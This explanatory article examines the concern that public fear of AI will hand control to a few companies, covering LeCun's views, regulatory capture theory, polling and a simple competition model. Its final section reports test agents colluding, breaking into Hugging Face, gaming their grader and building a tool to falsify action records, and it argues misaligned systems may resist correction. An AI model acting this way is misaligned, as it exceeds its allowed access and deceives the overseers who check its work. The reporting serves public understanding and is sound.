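# The concern that fear of AI will concentrate it in a few large companies

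## The worry that fear of AI will leave it to a few companies

The concentration concern is the worry that a few large companies will control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and that everyone else will have to depend on them. Many who hold it also think public fear of AI makes this more likely. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X on 29 October 2023 that if campaigns of "fear-mongering" about AI succeeded, the result would be a "catastrophe" in which "a small number of companies will control AI" (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023).

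LeCun was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Tegmark had suggested that LeCun was not taking arguments about AI doom seriously, according to the news aggregator Best of AI. In the text that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public. He wrote that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open AI research. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with LeCun. He did not accuse them of seeking profit, but in his account the companies were using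 fears that the scientists raised.

LeCun called this a catastrophe more for its effect on culture and democracy than for its effect on prices. LeCun argued that AI systems would become the repository of human knowledge and culture, so whoever ran the platforms would control people's "entire digital diet". If regulators eliminated open AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would have that control. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes LeCun's preferred alternative as something closer to Wikipedia, with contributions from everyone. Meta had a stake in open AI because it was giving away its Llama models and stood to gain if other developers built on them. The Decoder responded that a researcher of LeCun's standing could choose an employer, and may have started Meta's open strategy in the first place.

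### Two claims

The concern combines two claims that can stand or fall separately:

- It would be bad if a few companies controlled advanced AI.
- Public fear of AI makes that more likely.

Many people accept only one of the two claims, that concentration would be bad and that fear of AI will cause it. An economist might worry about concentration but expect the price of chips and data centres to produce it however the public feels. Someone else might agree that fear will reduce the number of AI companies and welcome this, because governments can watch five companies more easily than five thousand. The claims also need different evidence. Whether concentration would be bad, and how bad compared with other dangers, is partly a question of values. One can check whether fear causes it by looking at how laws and restrictions have affected competition.

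Neither claim requires believing that AI is safe, though LeCun more or less believed it was. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that in a Financial Times interview shortly before the post, LeCun called the idea that the AI of the day could wipe out humanity "preposterous" and argued that its models lacked real reasoning and planning. But LeCun also saw "no question" that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in most areas. Someone who thinks the 2023 models were more capable than LeCun did can still share the concern about concentration. If anything, the concern grows as the technology improves, since a more capable system gives its owner more power.

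### The terms, and two other positions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and, with enough computing power, run or modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own service or a licensed partner.

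Dependence means relying on a supplier that one cannot leave without serious loss. Suppose a hospital builds its record-keeping around one closed model. The developer can raise the price, change how the model behaves or close the account, and the hospital can do little about it if switching would take years. If the hospital had instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, it would keep a working copy, but it would still need somebody to train the next model.

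People who hold the loss-of-control position think the gravest danger is a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, that people cannot correct. Developers can retrain a weak misaligned system or switch it off, but a system much more capable than they are might prevent both. In its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the Future of Life Institute reported a warning from leading experts that "we do not know how to control superintelligence". The institute still favours controllable AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. On this view, the number of companies matters less than whether any of them builds an uncontrollable system, and more competitors can increase the danger because more companies might build one.

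The open-access position is that capable AI models should be widely available to use, inspect and modify. LeCun also holds this position. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes him as writing that AI platforms "need" to be open source and free so that everyone can contribute to them. The usual objection is misuse, which means people using an AI system to do deliberate harm. Critics of Meta's releases worried about disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism. In misuse, unlike misalignment, the harmful intention is the user's, so a perfectly obedient model would help a bioterrorist.

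Open access and the concern about concentration are often raised together, and LeCun's post did not separate them, but open access is about how developers should release their models, while the concern is about who ends up with power. A person who worries about concentration might trust antitrust law more than open weights, or might accept that some models are too dangerous to publish. A scientist might want the weights simply to study them.

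### OpenAI's founding aims

The fear of concentrated AI is older than the argument about regulating it. OpenAI, whose head was among those LeCun accused, began as a nonprofit, and one of its main purposes was to address that fear. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders thought the field needed a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

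The announcement now reads that way on OpenAI's site. The press release that the Future of Life Institute published the same day, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), instead ends the sentence with "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" is a large qualification, because it means the founders were asking for distribution only up to the point where it becomes dangerous. They did not try to say where that point lies, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

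OpenAI soon changed its wording. The mission statement in its 2016 and 2017 filings called for distributing AI's "benefits" widely and evenly, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, has a section headed "Broadly distributed benefits". In that section, OpenAI committed to avoid uses of AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Spreading the benefits of AI is a more modest aim than spreading AI itself. One company could do it alone, by selling a cheap service or giving away money, without ever releasing the model.

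Although OpenAI disliked concentrated power, elsewhere in the Charter it was prepared to accept some for the sake of safety. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it published. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it feared a race that left no time for precautions. Keeping that promise would leave one fewer independent developer just as the technology became most powerful.

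OpenAI still uses this language. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either "a small handful of companies" will hold power by controlling superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralized way, and that the second is much better. Altman proposed giving general AI to as many people as possible and making key decisions about it through democratic processes, rather than leaving them to the labs alone. The Decoder pointed out that this plan lacked competing providers, so OpenAI could give everybody access and remain a central supplier. Users would then have a very capable tool but still be dependent in the sense defined above. Altman also allowed that OpenAI might at times have to trade some of its users' "empowerment" for more "resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand new risks from AI.

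A company's principles are weak evidence of what it will do, but they show that LeCun and the head of a company he accused can both say that control by a few companies would be bad. The sharper disagreements are over what counts as spreading power and whether fear of AI concentrates it.

### How afraid the public is

Fear of AI is common in the United States. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and published the results on 8 October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about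 eight in ten adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 38% were "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned". Roser interprets the combined 73% as the share who believe the risk exists. That is reasonable, but the question did not measure how likely people think the threat is, and even those who think it unlikely could agree that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival.

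The number is lower when the question is stricter. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, in an October 2026 Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). And 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, a fear of depending on the technology, whoever supplies it. Public fear of AI therefore covers several different risks, and a politician who responds to it could be responding to fear of hacking or layoffs as easily as to fear of extinction.

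Many Americans would also welcome slower AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll also found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. By then, several heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

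The public is afraid of AI and also wary of the companies that make it. The most direct recent question comes from Scott Rasmussen's July 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters for the Napolitan News Service (2025), in which 59% said AI gives more power to the technology companies that create it than to the people who use it. When YouGov asked 2,064 adults for CBS News in May 2026 why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said a top motive was to give the companies more power (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

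Another YouGov poll, of 1,275 adults in July 2026, found that 71% thought big technology companies had too much power and 2% thought they had too little. Fewer than one in five trusted those companies to manage the development of AI. The Little Tech Association, a lobby for smaller technology firms, commissioned the poll and wants this kind of finding, as Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) cautions. Pollsters without that interest have found something similar. In 2019 more voters told Fox News that they worried about the government (58%) than about big technology companies (35%), but by 2026 more worried about the companies, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

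Distrust extends beyond the companies to other institutions. Nearly half of respondents in the Little Tech poll did not trust any institution, including small businesses and Congress, to manage AI. Two-thirds of respondents in the CBS poll doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately.

People answering these questions did not have to weigh their fear of AI against their fear of the companies. Someone who wants AI slowed down and thinks technology firms are too powerful could support or oppose a safety rule that would slow AI but strengthen the largest firms. The polls show that there is plenty of fear of AI for a company or a legislator to appeal to, but not that acting on it would concentrate the industry.

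## How fear could turn into control by a few companies

People who worry that fear will concentrate AI usually have a sequence like this in mind:

1. Frightened voters and politicians demand rules for AI.
2. Lawmakers know little about the technology, so they take advice and draft rules from incumbents, the companies already established at the frontier.
3. The rules make it more expensive to develop a frontier model, or illegal to do so without permission.
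4. Fewer companies develop frontier models.
5. Everyone else comes to depend on the ones that remain.

Each step makes the next more likely without guaranteeing it. If each had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be only about one in three. The strength of the concern therefore depends on how likely each step is to lead to the next, and on how easily something could interrupt it.

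### From fear to rules

Many Americans are pessimistic about AI as well as afraid of it. In a Pew Research poll, 16% expected it to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad, according to Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) thinks feelings like these tend to lead to legislation. He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and lawmaking that has repeated from the printing press to elevators, comic books and ChatGPT. Dickinson opposes special laws for new technologies and chose cases that support this view. His cases are panics that led to laws, so they don't show how often a panic passed without one. But American legislators have responded to AI. Dickinson cites a count of 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025.

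Most bills never become law. Many of the AI laws that states have passed deal with deepfakes or automated decisions about people, which have little to do with who may train a frontier model.

Fear might also fade before it produces a law, if legislators wait. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, quotes two policy analysts who think fear of a new technology rises, peaks and then declines as people get used to it. But more than three years later, the fear has not gone away. Voters who distrust technology companies are more likely to interrupt the process, by pushing instead for antitrust cases or for rules on how companies use AI, which need not keep competitors out.

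Some incumbents are trying to stop the rules. Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. This spending would be strange if large companies reliably profited from AI rules. Meta apparently expects these particular rules to cost it more than it would gain from reduced competition.

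### Who writes the rules

Dickinson argues that legislators who decide to regulate AI will lack two kinds of knowledge. Government agencies struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, and even an agency full of specialists would not know how a company tunes its models in practice or weighs one risk against another. Officials therefore ask the companies, which tend to recommend what they already do and call it best practice. Competitors that build their models differently or have fewer staff will find the resulting rule harder to meet.

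Dickinson's main example is from privacy law. Californian legislators rushed to pass the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative, and relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Large firms could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson also points to a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI recommended that the US government ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor it described as state-controlled.

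Howard thought something similar was happening with AI safety in 2023. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licensing, which would require official permission to build or release a model. Howard pointed out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google, or to organisations that took money from those companies' investors.

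For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on industry influence about regulatory capture. Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, but the interviewees' main fear was that companies would obtain weak regulation or none at all. Weak regulation may leave the public unprotected, but it does not keep anyone out of the industry. The fear of weak rules and the fear of rules that shut out competitors could still both come true, because the rule that suits an incumbent best is easy for it to meet and hard for a newcomer.

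AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) identifies 249 cases in 100 articles about AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 that fit known patterns of corporate capture. This is good evidence that companies try hard to shape AI policy, but it isn't evidence that they made the rules harder on small competitors.

Governments would need the companies less if they had their own experts. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research with money from outside the industry, and giving civil society groups more access to policymakers.

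### Why a company might want regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that companies normally welcome rules on their own business. His thesis was that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

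By Stigler's figures, US limits on oil imports cost American buyers $5 billion or more a year, while refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. He argued that refiners still preferred the limits because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered refining to collect it, whereas an import quota kept the gains among existing firms. He concluded that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously, even though truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates.

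Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. If a rule costs 200 million people $10 a year each, they lose $2 billion together, but few of them will spend a week studying the rule to save $10. If five companies split that $2 billion equally, each stands to gain $400 million a year, which is a strong reason to hire lobbyists.

Stigler's theory also gives reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. He found that states were less likely to license occupations whose members work for businesses, since businesses have the money and the motive to resist. Frontier companies sell to many large businesses, and chip makers would lose sales if there were fewer developers. Politics can also favour small firms. When the government first handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

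A ProMarket retrospective on Stigler's article says that he "overclaims". When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing earlier, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a softer version that his colleague Sam Peltzman later defended, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs so much that established companies handle it far better than small innovators, and many smaller banks left the business after the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Peltzman's version is more useful for AI because it applies even if the dangers are real and the industry never asked for the rule.

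### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, another economist, joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers provide money.

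Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care about the details of a law. They want it to ban selling alcohol on Sundays, but not drinking it. His best real example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of dirty coal, because the rule took away the advantage of cleaner western coal. A rule that only limited emissions would have let each plant find the cheapest way to comply.

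The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has applied Yandle's idea to AI, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The AI companies would then be the bootleggers, but the fit is imperfect. Yandle's bootleggers had no view about the dangers of drink, while several heads of AI companies say they fear what they are building, so one person can be both Baptist and bootlegger.

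This can happen without anyone lying. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, grants that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. A company might honestly believe that every frontier model needs the forty safety tests it runs on its own, and tell a legislator so. If the legislator puts those tests into a bill and it passes, a newcomer with a different and perhaps better approach has to run them anyway. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a similar drift in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he calls many leaders of frontier companies thoughtful people who face hard problems.

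These coalitions do break up, but it can take decades. Yandle's 1983 article describes how microwave and satellite technology undermined AT&T's telephone monopoly, and how rising energy prices, new aircraft and published research helped end the regulation of airline competition. The airlines had been protected for four decades by then.

### How many companies a rule removes

Whether a rule leaves fewer developers depends on how its cost compares with everything else a developer has to pay for. A simple model of competition makes the comparison easier. Suppose n identical companies sell the same product, and each decides how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given. Demand is linear, so each extra unit on the market lowers the price by the same amount. Then each company earns

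S / (n + 1)²

a year before fixed costs. S measures the size of the market. In full, it is (a − c)²/b, where a is the highest price any customer would pay, c is the cost of supplying one more unit, and b is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Each company also pays a fixed cost F, which for an AI developer is largely the cost of training its models. New companies enter as long as the next one would earn at least F.

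Let S be $40 billion:

| Companies in the market | Each earns before fixed costs |
|---|---|
| 2 | $4.44 billion |
| 3 | $2.50 billion |
| 4 | $1.60 billion |
| 5 | $1.11 billion |
| 6 | $0.82 billion |

If F is $1 billion, five companies survive, because a sixth could not cover its costs. If F is $4 billion, only two survive, the margin between price and cost doubles, and the companies sell 20% less in total.

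A safety rule that costs each company $10 million a year in staff and paperwork would raise F from $1 billion to $1.01 billion, and five companies would still survive. The rule would have to cost each of them more than $111 million a year before the fifth left the market. Ordinary compliance costs therefore matter very little at the frontier, and critics who complain about forms and audits are making a weak argument.

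The same $10 million rule affects smaller firms differently. In a market a hundredth of the size, where S is $400 million and F is $10 million, five companies also survive without the rule. The rule doubles each company's fixed costs, and only three survive. A start-up with revenue of $5 million could not afford to comply.

If the government licenses only two companies, the industry will have two companies, even if applying is free. Licensing is also far more profitable for them than high fixed costs. When high fixed costs have reduced the industry to two, each company pays $4 billion out of its $4.44 billion and keeps $0.44 billion. When licensing limits the industry to two and the fixed cost, F, is still $1 billion, each keeps $3.44 billion, compared with $0.11 billion when there were five companies. The extra profit explains why Stigler expected an industry to ask for control over entry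 before anything else, and why Howard singled out licensing in the 2023 white paper. Howard added that a board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology could itself become the most powerful group in the world.

The figures are invented, but a fixed cost in the billions is realistic. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model at that level. Real companies are not identical, and many have spent years losing money to gain customers. The market may also grow. If S rises to $160 billion while F rises to $4 billion, five companies survive again, so rising costs reduce the number of companies only when they grow faster than the industry's revenue.

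More developers could also survive if governments regulated applications of AI and left research and development alone, as both LeCun and Howard want. The burden would then fall on a hospital or bank that uses a model, not on whoever trains it. Foreign competition could also keep the number of developers up, because American rules do not bind Chinese developers. Their open-weight models trailed the American frontier by about four months in September 2026, according to *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* by the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2026). Customers who distrust a Chinese model can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to move its abilities into a model they trust. Doctorow concludes that American companies could escape competition only if the government banned the Chinese models as well.

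### What dependence looks like

Customers can have few suppliers without depending on them. Doctorow is known for his account of what happens once customers find it hard to leave. As the Harvard Gazette's *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (2026) summarises it, an online platform attracts users with good terms, then treats them worse to benefit its business customers, and finally treats the business customers worse to increase its own profits. By then, people hate the service but struggle to leave it.

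Doctorow does not think AI companies have this power yet. When he asked makers of AI gadgets at the Consumer Electronics Show what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, they all said they could switch with a click. This evidence is anecdotal and covers only gadgets, and a hospital with years of records in one system could not switch so quickly. Easy switching would also do little to protect customers if licensing left only two suppliers with the same prices and terms.

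A supplier's terms of use can matter more than its price. The US Department of Defense has argued with Anthropic over what the military may do with the company's models. The department says AI companies should permit every lawful use. Platformer points out that almost no federal law covers military AI, so "lawful" would allow nearly anything. Many people may be glad that Anthropic held out for limits, but a private company was setting rules for the armed forces that Congress had not set. Few customers have the Pentagon's bargaining power, so most have to accept a supplier's terms or go without.

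Suppliers can also withdraw the service, and that fear makes dependence a national question. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) records that LeCun, who has left Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, gave evidence to a British parliamentary group on 26 January 2026. The CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) quotes him as warning that countries "cannot afford" to have AI assistants controlled by a handful of American or Chinese companies. He said some assistants will run on people's own devices, but most will run in the cloud, which raises questions of jurisdiction. If an American developer or its government ended the service, a British customer could only find another supplier.

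Researchers also depend on developers for access to models. Shortly before Konwinski wrote, Anthropic had drawn criticism for a policy that could make a product's answers worse, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objected less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to set it. He adds that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but can now hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems. Howard had explained in 2023 that access through a chat window is not enough, because people who hold a model's weights can modify it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so they improve faster than people who can only send it questions.

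LeCun worried most, then as in 2023, about control over what people read. In January he said the biggest risk he saw in AI's future was that a few companies would capture information through proprietary systems. He wanted a wide variety of AI assistants, for the same reason that a country needs a variety of news media. Howard similarly argued that if a secret model stands between people and all their information, its owner can shape what they believe and censor what it likes. This kind of dependence is the hardest to detect. Customers notice a price rise at once, but someone who gets the news from a single assistant has nothing to compare it with.

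### Where these critics part ways

Howard, Konwinski, LeCun and Doctorow all oppose control of AI by a few companies, but they have very different ideas about the technology and what is concentrating it.

| | View of AI's dangers | What would concentrate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Howard (2023) | Possibly catastrophic, but nobody knows | Licensing and safety rules for developing models |
| LeCun (January 2026) | AI is still very far from animal or human intelligence | Proprietary platforms, and rules on research |
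| Konwinski (July 2026) | Real, including cyberattacks and biological weapons | The cost of training, and companies' own limits on access |
| Doctorow (September 2026) | Talk of superintelligence is a scare story | Government permission for companies to stop competing |

Howard's argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so someone who believes in superintelligence can accept nearly all of it. If AI stopped improving, he wrote, rules on development would at worst let some companies capture a valuable market, and "we can live with that". He feared what would happen if AI became the most powerful technology in history and only a few companies had full use of it. Everyone else who wanted power would then try to buy, steal or build their own model, and he expected this imbalance to end in violence or subjugation.

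Doctorow's argument is almost the opposite, because he thinks frontier companies are weak. Customers leave as soon as a competitor releases a better model, so each company must keep spending to hold its position. The companies would like to agree to stop, but antitrust law forbids it. A government that believed in an extinction risk could let them, and after several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Doctorow was among those who accused them of wanting this. His description of AI as a "word-guessing program" badly understates what the models could do by then, but his argument about competition doesn't depend on it. If the description were right, though, the stakes would be lower, because a cartel that sells modestly useful software can overcharge its customers but not rule them. Anyone who wants to combine Doctorow's account of the companies' motives with Howard's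 fear for society has to decide how powerful the technology is.

Unlike the other three accounts, Konwinski's requires no new law. He sees private companies restricting access on their own, often partly for safety, while high costs keep everyone else out. In 2023 Howard estimated that a frontier model cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford, and he thought volunteers might train models by pooling their gaming computers. A frontier model now costs several billion dollars, which far fewer can afford. Konwinski rejects unconditional openness and wants a research commons with enough computing power to work near the frontier.

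### Whether the speaker's motive matters

One reply to Doctorow is that a company can profit from a warning and still be right. The headline of his column in The Nerve, *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), suggests the executives are pretending. He had been more careful a day earlier in *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026), which reports the writer Cal Newport's argument that years of consistent words and actions prove many executives are truly afraid. Doctorow accepts that some are sincere and thinks they share their boardrooms with cynics.

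Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, supports Newport. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness* quotes him denying that the warnings are a "marketing stunt" and saying that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for more than three years and had less to gain from their marketing once he left. This is one person's account, but it fits the rest of the evidence better than the theory that everyone is pretending.

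People who warn about AI can be sincere and still be wrong. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) separates two claims they often make together. The first is that the public should trust them to keep AI safe, and it is fair to respond by examining their record and interests, much as an employer checks a job applicant's references. The second is that AI is very likely to kill everyone, which Duncan thinks has to be argued on its merits. He finds this claim wildly overconfident, so he has no stake in defending the people who make it.

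A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. If a company would issue the same warning either way because it profits in both cases, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety, and a listener should rely on the other evidence. Much of that evidence comes from people with no AI company to protect. The critics also have interests of their own. LeCun runs an AI company, and Doctorow published a book about AI in June 2026.

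Knowing why people support a rule is more useful for judging its details than for judging whether the danger is real. Alcohol does harm people, even though bootleggers made money from Sunday closing laws. Yandle listed signs that a rule may serve existing producers: exemptions for them, stricter standards for new producers, and a requirement to use a particular technology instead of reaching a particular result. An AI bill that made newcomers pass a test but exempted every model already on sale would deserve suspicion even if all the warnings about AI were true.

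## The case for restricting advanced AI to prevent loss of control

The main reason to fear a loss of control is how developers make AI systems. They train a frontier model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing out its aims line by line as they would in an ordinary program. They then run tests to work out what it has learned. If the tests catch every shortcut, a model that has learned to get high scores will behave like one that has learned to do what people want, but few tests catch every shortcut.

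A misaligned system may also resist correction, because almost any aim gives it a reason to. It will fail at its task if someone switches it off or retrains it halfway through, so a system that plans well may treat its supervisors as obstacles. It has similar reasons to gain more computing power and access, and to hide whatever would make people step in. It needs no malice or self-awareness to do any of this. Developers may also see little of the problem until they have built a system capable enough to act this way.

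People who take this argument seriously disagree about how much restriction it justifies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "hidden assumption" that a capable AI would pursue one narrow goal to the exclusion of everything else. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay, replied that this is "a carefully argued conclusion". If a model's behavior depends on how carefully it is trained, careful companies could go ahead. But nobody should build the most capable systems yet if training produces ruthless ones by default, because better procedures would not help much.

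### The Hugging Face incident

The most cited evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

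OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, with instructions to attack each practice program through one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They worked together mostly to fool the system they expected to grade them. About 700 took part in the break-in, mainly to find out how the grading worked, and they reached private records.

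The agents' written reasoning makes this more than an ordinary security failure. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents also built a tool for falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small trials of it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI was not using the strict grader the agents expected. A much simpler cheat, which they had worked out within hours, would have earned full marks.

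The incident shows that a large group of agents can organise to break rules they recognise, and continue for days before anyone stops them. It is weaker evidence that AI will resist human correction. Where the agents wrote about falsifying records, they wanted to deceive an automated grader, not a person. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of those still running noted this and waited, though one first considered making itself a new credential. The circumstances also made misbehaviour more likely. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and OpenAI had switched off the filters against hacking on the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

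Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it misled them about an attack it had taken part in.

Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). All of these cases began in tests, so they are poor evidence of how often models do this in ordinary use. But they do show that, within a few months, several well-funded developers failed to contain their own models. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety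 laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### Speed and competition

The incident was one of two things that changed Amodei's mind about the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) predicted that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. METR's investigators did not make this prediction.

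His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build the next generation of AI. If the first generation takes six months to build and each one halves the time needed for the next, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and any number of generations take less than a year in total. In practice, chip shortages and slow experiments would break this pattern. But even a few steps of it would leave people much less time to study each model before it helped build the next.

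Many people inside the companies share this worry. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to the text reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they wanted the ability to slow development but did not call for a pause, and that they disagreed among themselves. Of the 1,134 people on an early copy of the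 list preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 signed anonymously.

The signatories did not simply slow down themselves because, as they put it, each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a standard problem in game theory. Imagine two companies that can each either test a model for longer or release it early, with these invented payoffs, where higher is better:

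| | B tests for longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for longer** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

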